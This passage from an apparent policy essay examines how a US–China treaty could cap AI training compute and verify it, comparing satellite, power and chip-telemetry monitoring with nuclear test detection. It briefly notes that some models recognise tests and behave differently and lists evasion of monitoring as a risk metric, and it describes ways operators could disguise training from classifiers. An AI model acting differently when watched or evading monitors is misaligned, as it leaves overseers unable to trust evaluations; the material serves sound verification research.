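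There are reasons for caution here. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which can affect the scores, and it measured them on a small amount of text. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Pretraining has also started improving again, with a large drop in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, so a limit on it would slow developers more now than it would have in 2024.

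A treaty can close part of the gap by capping a model's cumulative compute. If the cap applied to each run separately, a developer could pretrain a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, post-train it with another 9 × 10²⁵, and report two legal runs. The cap should cover all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors, including the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions solved a similar problem by applying the weapons limit to civil blasts. But cumulative counting leaves out inference after the model is finished, and it understates the effect of post-training methods that improve a model greatly with little compute.

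### Lowering the threshold over time

The obvious remedy for decay is to lower the limit on a schedule, with negotiators agreeing on a value for g and dividing the limit by it every year. Nuclear treaties had scheduled reductions too, but much smaller ones. The ceiling in SALT II would have fallen by only about 6%, while a compute limit that tracked g = 3 would fall by two thirds in its first year.

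The timetable is only as accurate as the guess for g behind it. If negotiators assume g = 2.1 and the true figure is 2.83, the limit will be 4.4 times too high after five years. If they assume 1.5 and the true figure is 3, it will be 32 times too high after five years and about a thousand times too high after ten. If they guess too high, the rule would start to forbid harmless work. Even an accurate timetable eventually lowers the limit far enough to cover ordinary research. At g = 3, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP falls to 10²¹ in about ten and a half years, and a handful of H100s can perform that much computation in a few days or weeks.

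If a regulator can change the threshold, the first guess does not have to be permanent. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. The European Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also place a model below the threshold in the same category, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not belong there.

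American rules have been less flexible. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses the same threshold and includes the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

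These laws are only a partial precedent for a treaty. Crossing the threshold triggers paperwork and testing, not a prohibition, so a badly placed threshold does limited damage. The Commission also acts with authority that EU member states have already granted. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would want a veto, and the side with the better algorithms would gain from keeping the limit unchanged. That side could also hide how good its algorithms were.

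Negotiators could reduce this problem by having the limit fall automatically unless both parties agree to hold it. A deadlock would then leave the limit too strict instead of too loose. This would protect the treaty's purpose but make a party more likely to withdraw, especially once the limit begins to affect its commercial models.

### Using capability as the trigger

A treaty could also regulate what models can do instead of using compute as a proxy. For example, it might require a developer to stop and accept inspection once a model can carry out AI research without human help. Better algorithms, longer post-training and more inference would all count, because the test would measure their combined result.

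Nobody can test a model until it has been built, and by then the weights exist. Developers can try to predict what a model will be able to do, but Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the field has no strong basis for predicting how training inputs affect particular capabilities. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

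Tests also give weak evidence of safety. A good score proves that a model can do something, but a bad score may mean only that the testers failed to bring the ability out. Some models recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently. Scher adds that nobody can currently establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and inspectors can't test a model they don't know about. Scher would therefore use evaluations to spot unexplained jumps in capability that call for an investigation. That role seems right, but it is much weaker than the one seismic records of explosions play in a test ban.

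### Restricting research

All of these remedies allow for algorithms improving. A more drastic one is to try to stop the improvement by forbidding research that would raise g. If restrictions brought g down to 1.1, a tenfold decay would take about 24 years instead of two or three, and negotiators could revise the limit at a normal diplomatic pace.

Verifying compliance with such a ban is hard because much of the research uses little compute. Scher cites a study finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. This weakens the case for a cap that relies on counting chips, since people could keep improving algorithms on equipment too small to regulate.

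The scale effects that Gundlach and colleagues found suggest the opposite. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need a bigger cluster, which is easier to find than a small one. There are also few such researchers. Scher estimates tens of thousands overall, including thousands of technical staff at the frontier companies.

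Scher catalogs 28 mechanisms for checking or supporting a research ban, in four groups:

- Eight aim at secret projects. They include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve apply to organizations that declare themselves, such as today's AI companies. Examples are resident auditors, AI tools that screen research code, and advance registration of research plans.
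- Five concern chips that inspectors already monitor. They include reviews of training code and data, and classifiers that look for forbidden research in what users ask a model to do.
- Three try to stop research-capable models, algorithms and data from spreading.

Auditing and classifying AI research both have nuclear precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American power plants since 1978, and American law classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default. Those rules cover a narrow subject, though. Much AI research is ordinary programming and mathematics, and Scher leaves open which parts an agreement should forbid. Until that is defined, auditors and classification officials won't know what to look for.

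Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence work as the most useful tools against secret projects, and automated review as the best for declared organizations. Under another of the proposals, which is particularly useful for a compute cap, inspectors would check the code of every large training run for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. A secret team might still invent a better algorithm, but using it on a monitored cluster would expose it, so the team would also have to build a large hidden cluster.

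Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors avoid illegal work. That estimate considers human researchers, but AI already does a growing share of the work. Once AI systems can do all of it, a violator will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Intrusive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about.

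A research ban would carry high political risks. Scher acknowledges that governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or watch dissidents, and is uncertain whether verification would be easy enough. A ban may make sense as part of a full halt, but it would be a very heavy-handed way to protect the compute threshold in a treaty that only limits the size of training runs.

### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

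OpenAI proposed another yardstick in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text and base shared safety standards partly on the result. For a text of n tokens that the model has not seen, the calculation is:

L = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

perplexity = e^L

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and L is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

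Unlike the other remedies for the decay of a compute threshold, a limit on pretraining loss adjusts automatically as algorithms improve. With a more efficient algorithm, the model reaches a lower loss for the same compute and hits the limit sooner, so nobody has to estimate g. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Developers can also forecast loss before a run and track it during the run, so they could stop before crossing the limit, which a capability trigger does not allow.

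KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on some of its internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the mathematics model. Small differences in log-perplexity evidently go with large differences in what models can do.

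Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman gave no number for that limit, named nobody to check compliance and set no penalty. So far, the proposal is an invitation to other companies and is far from being treaty text.

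Choosing the threshold would be difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Negotiators in 1974 knew what 150 kilotons could destroy, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what a model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the disclosure and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but names three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the details.

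Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability scale that Anthropic uses internally. Lorica adds that o3, which scores 149, also has roughly the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A cap on pretraining compute would have had the same flaw, since GPT-4.5 came from an unusually large pretraining run. A perplexity threshold therefore doesn't decay as a compute threshold does, but it misses the gains from post-training just as much.

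Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no downside, by training in a way that makes the loss look worse but leaves the finished model just as strong. Even honest measurements are hard to compare, because loss depends on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that even on the same text, the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because confidence also affects the score.

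The last objection is that a rule limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that developers could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. A compute cap that left out post-training would likewise push companies toward reinforcement learning.

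Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has a commercial interest in which rule the industry adopts, but both the scores and OpenAI's published curve support Kaplan's main point. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also proposed combining loss with other measurements, so their positions are closer than the exchange might suggest.

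Loss may be more useful for updating a compute cap than for replacing one. If developers confidentially reported the compute and loss of each pretraining run, with loss measured on the same text, a treaty body could calculate g every year from current models instead of relying on estimates that end in 2023. Developers would have a motive to understate their efficiency, because a low g would keep the limit high. Inspectors would therefore have to repeat some of the measurements. The body would still need tests of finished models to account for post-training.

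## Finding an undeclared training run from outside

Reports of compute and loss cover only the runs that developers declare. A party could break a cap by training a model at an undeclared facility, and the other parties would have to detect the run from outside. Monitors of nuclear tests have faced a similar task since the 1950s and have become very good at it, mainly because few other events resemble a large explosion.

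### What a nuclear explosion gives off

A nuclear explosion releases its energy in a tiny fraction of a second and sends a shock through whatever surrounds the device. The shock produces seismic waves in rock, infrasound (sound too low for people to hear) in the air, and hydroacoustic waves in the sea. Hydroacoustic waves can cross an ocean because a layer of deep water channels sound. The explosion also creates radioactive particles and gases. The most useful of these for detection is radioactive xenon, which hardly reacts with anything and can seep through cracks in the rock for weeks after an underground test.

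The International Monitoring System, the sensor network for the 1996 test ban, has stations for each kind of signal. The station counts below come from the CTBTO, the Vienna organization that runs the network, and the detection limits come from the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012).

| Signal | Planned stations | Smallest explosion the network can detect |
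|---|---|---|
| Seismic waves | 170 | Underground: 0.22 to 0.56 kilotons worldwide, 0.09 to 0.22 in Asia, Europe and North Africa |
| Hydroacoustic waves | 11 | Underwater: 0.01 kilotons, and below 0.001 in most of the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | In the air: 1 kiloton over 90 to 95% of the Earth's surface, much less where stations are dense |
| Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | In the air: about 0.001 kilotons in most places |

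The seismic limits assume a 90% chance that at least three stations record the explosion, which is enough to estimate its location. The limits are ranges because rock types differ. They also date from 2007, when the network was less complete. By February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities (which include 16 laboratories) had been certified. The CTBTO (2026) put the network's overall capability at about half a kiloton of TNT, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

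After recording a signal, seismologists still have to identify its source, because the ground shakes all the time. They document more than 600 earthquakes a day, and miners set off several million tons of chemical explosives a year. The mix of waves helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault and produces relatively more shear and surface waves. Depth also helps, because a signal from more than ten kilometers down is unlikely to be a bomb.

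To estimate the yield, analysts use a formula fitted to past tests:

m = A + B × log₁₀ Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. B is about 0.75 for most tests above one kiloton, and A depends on the local rock. The National Research Council gives A as 4.45 for the old Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan and 4.05 for Nevada. An explosion of 150 kilotons, the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, would register as magnitude 6.1 in Kazakhstan and 5.7 in Nevada.

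### How the network performed in North Korea and China

More than 20 seismic stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, although the explosion was small and the monitoring network was only 60% operational. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometers away, detected traces of xenon that confirmed the explosion was nuclear, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

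North Korea's sixth and largest nuclear test took place on 3 September 2017. According to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection, and member states received an automatic analysis about an hour later. Within two days, human analysts had narrowed the location to 109 square kilometers, well under the 1,000 the treaty allows for an on-site inspection. They put the magnitude at 6.1 and judged the event consistent with a man-made explosion.

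The yield was harder to estimate. Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues (2019), in *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test*, calculated a magnitude of 6.2 and a yield of about 400 kilotons, but warned that the shape of the mountain above the test may have inflated the figure. The Kazakh version of the formula, which the National Research Council considers suitable for North Korea, gives about 215 kilotons for the same magnitude.

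The evidence that the 2017 explosion was nuclear is also weaker than the evidence for 2006. The CTBTO reports that it detected no radioactivity from the test. Gaebler and colleagues think xenon recorded at a Russian station the following month may have leaked from the site, but they can't be sure. Few people doubt that it was a nuclear test, since North Korea announced it and the explosion was enormous. An unannounced test that leaked nothing would be easier to dispute.

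The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020 shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of an event below the network's limit. Stations recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart in western China. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) places them more than 100 kilometers from the Lop Nur test site. Both were far smaller than what a 500-tonne explosion would have produced, and the CTBTO says it can't determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might settle such a dispute, but only once it enters into force.

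### What a training run gives off

Training produces none of these signals. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the outward signs are a building, a heavy and steady power draw, and a lot of cooling equipment.

The amount of energy is not the problem. Suppose a developer performs a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed, and that each chip, with its share of the server, draws about 1 kilowatt:

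Time = 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

Energy = 10⁸ watts × 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds = 2.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 60 kilotons of TNT

A data center training a model at a constant 100 megawatts for a month gives off about as much energy as a nuclear explosion with four times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. An underground test of that size would be about 120 times the monitoring network's detection limit. It would have a magnitude between 5.4 and 5.8, and seismic stations on several continents would record it within minutes. If the explosion takes a millionth of a second, its power is about 2.5 trillion times higher than the data center's. A data center of the same size that spent the month answering chatbot questions would give off much the same heat as the one training a model.

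Energy is also a poor guide to compute, because chips keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska has the capacity of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. A run of a given size would then give off almost two thirds less heat. A nuclear test ban doesn't have this problem, because it limits the energy of the explosion, and that same energy shakes the ground.

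Even a good view of the heat doesn't show what the chips are doing. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images taken from space, released one that shows activity at a huge data center in Rockdale, Texas. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. The Omaha site's owner and location are public, but Epoch AI can only speculate that Google DeepMind uses it. Chips exchange data in a distinctive pattern during training, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this data stays on the internal network.

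An outside observer can therefore find a building, but can't tell whether a forbidden run has taken place inside it.

### What satellite images show

Large AI data centers are fairly easy to recognize from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch's analysts count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, then work out the power supply and the probable number of chips. Where they had another figure for comparison, their model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of it.

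The method can go badly wrong when analysts mistake one kind of cooling equipment for another. That mistake led them to first estimate 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was impossible for its size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

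Satellite images are much better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one. Epoch usually learns about a data center from news reports, company announcements or earlier research, then looks for it in the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise concludes that the images are useful for tracking construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch or monitoring their daily operation. It deals mostly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings.

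Inspectors could still use images of a known site to test a party's declarations. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month show that parts of the foundation were still missing, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had permits for 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

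Construction also gives warning before a training run starts, whereas seismic stations detect a nuclear test only after it happens. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and the work is visible from space for much of that time. A government that spotted a large undeclared data center under construction could object before anyone trained a model there. It would get no such warning if the violator moved chips into an existing building.

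### How small a site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, examined how detection gets harder as sites shrink. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips already hidden. The eight proposals for international agreements they reviewed focus most on the monitored sites.

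Every method of finding a hidden site works less well on a smaller building. Size matters less for controlling monitored sites and chip production. Inspectors at a monitored site can shut off the power as a last resort, and so few companies can make advanced AI chips that governments could track or even halt production.

Cooling shows this most clearly. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where such equipment looks out of place. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling looks like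 the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The main test of this reasoning comes from Joshua Clymer, who built a program in 2025 that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small number of sites, and the result leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal in a real search. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 sites to rule out.

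Electricity records have the same problem. Data centers draw power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use more during the day. An electricity company would notice a customer drawing a steady 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and bitcoin mines also run around the clock. A 2023 estimate put the worldwide number of data centers at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, which was probably too low, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Ordinary businesses also commonly draw 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. Investigators would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government hiding a data center would be unlikely to allow.

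Other sensors add less. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the country, and their pictures still show only the outside of a building. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use in a search.

Researchers using public information have located only part of the world's AI chips. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote their study, Epoch AI had identified the sites of about 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It had concentrated on large sites, and it could trace far more chips to an owner than to a building. Epoch AI now estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a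 share of chips and the second is a share of computing capacity. Even at the top of that interval, about a fifth of the capacity would be unlocated, though most of the unlocated capacity is probably in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody is trying to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody has tried to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They can't rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

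How much this matters depends on the cap. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The table shows how large a site must be to reach each cap within a year.

| Cap on one run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | Power | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 79 megawatts | Probably, though a hidden site is possible |
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 8 megawatts | Uncertain, as it is just below the size that satellites reliably reveal |
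| 10²⁵ | 790 | 0.8 megawatts | Rarely, because the cooling resembles a hotel's |
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 0.08 megawatts | Almost never by outward signs |

Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a set level of compute. The limit is 10²⁷ FLOP in two of them, 10²⁵ in one and 10²⁴ in another. The strictest proposal would therefore ban runs small enough that a violator could carry them out in a shipping container, so its success would depend almost entirely on controlling chips.

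A looser cap gets harder to police over time. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the cap has to move down one row about every two years. A treaty that began at 10²⁷ FLOP would depend on finding 8-megawatt sites after two years and hotel-sized ones after four. More efficient chips would make policing harder still, since at the 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent projected for Omaha, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

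The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis using public data, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest size that can be detected. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but little research exists on how well a determined government could hide a large one. The study covers only specialized AI chips, not consumer hardware. It also doesn't examine legal or commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after someone discovers a violation.

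### Finding hidden chips by other means

A search for one large building may miss a training run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could spread large runs over sites that fall below the reporting limits researchers have proposed. Rahman recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers, using forensic accounting to trace money, and requiring owners to register clusters based on memory as well as speed.

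*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of detecting unauthorized training or data centers into three groups: those that work with little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that depend on special rules for advanced hardware. A government can start using the first group today, while the others require an agreement.

A chip registry would help most, because if inspectors know where every chip should be, a missing batch is a reason to investigate even when satellites show nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once tracking covers all new chips, the search for hidden sites only has to cover chips made before the agreement. Those chips will wear out and fall behind newer ones, so the problem should shrink with time, provided the registry is accurate and nobody builds a secret chip factory.

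People are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. All three could begin with relatively little preparation, whereas the monitoring technology still needs research. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement to these layers. Nobody knows how well the human methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

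A rough calculation shows why the number matters. If n people know about a secret project and each has an independent probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1% chance of exposing the project, a project of 300 people has a 95% chance of exposure and a project of 20 has an 18% chance. The true chances could be far lower, because employees don't decide independently and a government can select them for loyalty and threaten their families. As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people need to know about the project, which also makes exposure less likely.

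The nuclear precedent here is the hunt for secret enrichment plants. An enrichment plant also sits inside an ordinary-looking building and runs for months without emitting a signal that monitoring stations around the world would record. According to Baker, intelligence agencies volunteer tips to the IAEA, which compares them with its own limited information and then sends inspectors to the suspect site. In September 2009, for example, the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only a few days earlier, and inspectors visited it the next month.

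This approach has a mixed but somewhat encouraging record. According to Baker, none of the programs whose secret facilities the IAEA's older system missed produced a weapon before being discovered or abandoned. Those programs took years, which gave inspectors time to find them. An AI violator that already had enough chips could finish a run in a month or two, possibly before a tip reached anyone able to act on it.

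Intelligence can also be hard to use as evidence. The National Research Council judges American monitoring of nuclear tests to be better than the international network's, but says its secrecy can limit its use in diplomacy. The international stations give all member states the same data, so a government can point to a seismic record that its rival also has. No comparable network exists for data centers. If the United States accused China of running a secret cluster, it might have to choose between exposing a source and asking other countries to take its word.

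If governments had the right to demand challenge inspections, inspectors could confirm a tip without learning where it came from. They would need a fairly exact address. The test ban treaty allows an inspection to cover up to 1,000 square kilometers, which may be workable in a remote test area, but a city of that size has far too many buildings to search. Governments would also have to use the right, and none has ever done so under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

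A treaty could simplify inspections by requiring parties to declare every site above a certain computing capacity and treating any undeclared one as a violation. Once inspectors reached an undeclared site, they would need to establish only that the chips were there. They would have to distinguish training from inference only at declared sites. If the treaty instead prohibited only oversized training runs, inspectors would have to reconstruct what the chips had computed, perhaps after the operators had erased the records.

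## Telling training from inference inside a known data center

At a declared site, inspectors already know where the chips are, and a treaty can let them attach instruments and ask for records. They still have to work out what the chips are computing. An operator with permission to run a chatbot could use some of the same chips for a forbidden training run, and inspectors walking between the server racks would not see a difference.

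### How training and inference load the same chips

Pretraining repeats one cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. In each step, the chips predict the next tokens (the forward pass), calculate corrections (the backward pass) and use them to change the weights (the optimizer update). Each chip handles only part of the batch or part of the model, so the chips must combine their results over the network at every step, and all of them wait for the slowest. Thousands of chips therefore compute together and then communicate together, with heavy traffic across the whole cluster.

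Inference has no backward pass and no weight update. It begins with prefill, in which the chips process the whole prompt at once, limited mainly by their arithmetic speed. During the next phase, decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. Decode is limited by memory speed because the chips have to reread the model's weights from memory for every token. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sixteen H100s need about 15 milliseconds to read that much, but only about 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed to do the arithmetic for one token. Operators therefore generate tokens for many users at once, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Requests arrive at irregular times and differ in length, and most traffic stays within the small group of chips that holds one copy of the model.

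### Why reinforcement learning is a mixed case

Reinforcement learning relies on rollouts, which are the model's attempts at its tasks. Generating rollouts is inference. It usually runs on the same software that serves customers, and *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory speed limits it in the same way.

Rollouts take up most of the time in nearly every published measurement. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% of the time per step on one set of tasks and 58% on a version with longer answers. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58% to 71% for one model. The share was 65% to 72% in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), where a typical step in one setup took 100 seconds of generation and 31 seconds of training. *History Rhymes* (2025),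 which describes the training of leading models, reports the highest figures, with 84% for a coding model, 91% for a mathematics model, and over 95% when the developers allowed answers of 32,000 tokens or more.

These are shares of time, and generation's share of the FLOP is much lower. Training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating it, so if the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the FLOP. Generation takes so long because the chips spend most of that time waiting for data from memory. An inspector who counted only the hours that looked like training could miss most of a reinforcement learning run. One who counted FLOP but left out the rollouts would miss about a quarter of the FLOP, or more if the developer discarded many attempts.

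Rollouts do differ from serving customers in ways an inspector might notice. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the developer has the whole batch of tasks at the start, and that in the simplest setup the next update must wait for the slowest attempt. In one case *EfficientRollout* describes, 99% of attempts finished within 30 seconds and the last took about 123 seconds. Activity would rise and tail off with every batch. The chips also receive new weights after each update, whereas a chatbot's weights normally stay the same for weeks.

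Many newer systems run generation and training at the same time on separate groups of chips. An instrument attached to a generating chip would record only inference, so an inspector would have to look at the whole cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. This already seems to have happened with reinforcement learning, which is another reason to cap a model's cumulative compute.

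### How well instruments can classify the work

Researchers have for years classified computing jobs by their hardware traces. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but the records came from users who had no reason to hide anything. An inspector has to expect disguised workloads, which several experiments tested in 2026.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded nine of these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. They then tried to fool it over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. After retraining, it caught every disguise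 it had seen examples of. It caught between 43% and 87% of the hardest new ones, which they had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6% or better.

A violator can spread the extra energy that training needs over time but can't avoid using it, which puts a physical limit on disguise. However, software under the operator's control reports the readings, and it could replay a recording of permitted work instead. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their result conditional on chips with tamper-resistant readings and a secure way to send them.

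A separate instrument avoids that condition. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. The best clue was the optimizer update, which briefly lowers the chip's power draw because it mainly moves data in and out of memory.

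They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen examples. It caught the fourth, which mixes small updates into a large amount of inference, only 48% to 88% of the time until they added a rule that looks for the dip. Ordinary reinforcement learning also mixes a little updating with a lot of generation. The results reported from these experiments don't include reinforcement learning of a language model, so the accuracy may not carry over to the training method that is hardest to tell from inference.

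A monitor can learn what the permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else, without learning what training looks like. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded one chip while it processed prompts, generated text and sat idle, then hid 188 short episodes of training among the permitted inference. The monitor caught all 188, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

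At that false-alarm rate, a site with 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would give inspectors about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips before acting, and Kimpson did not test that. The rate is also uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. An alarm also means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but proves nothing by itself.

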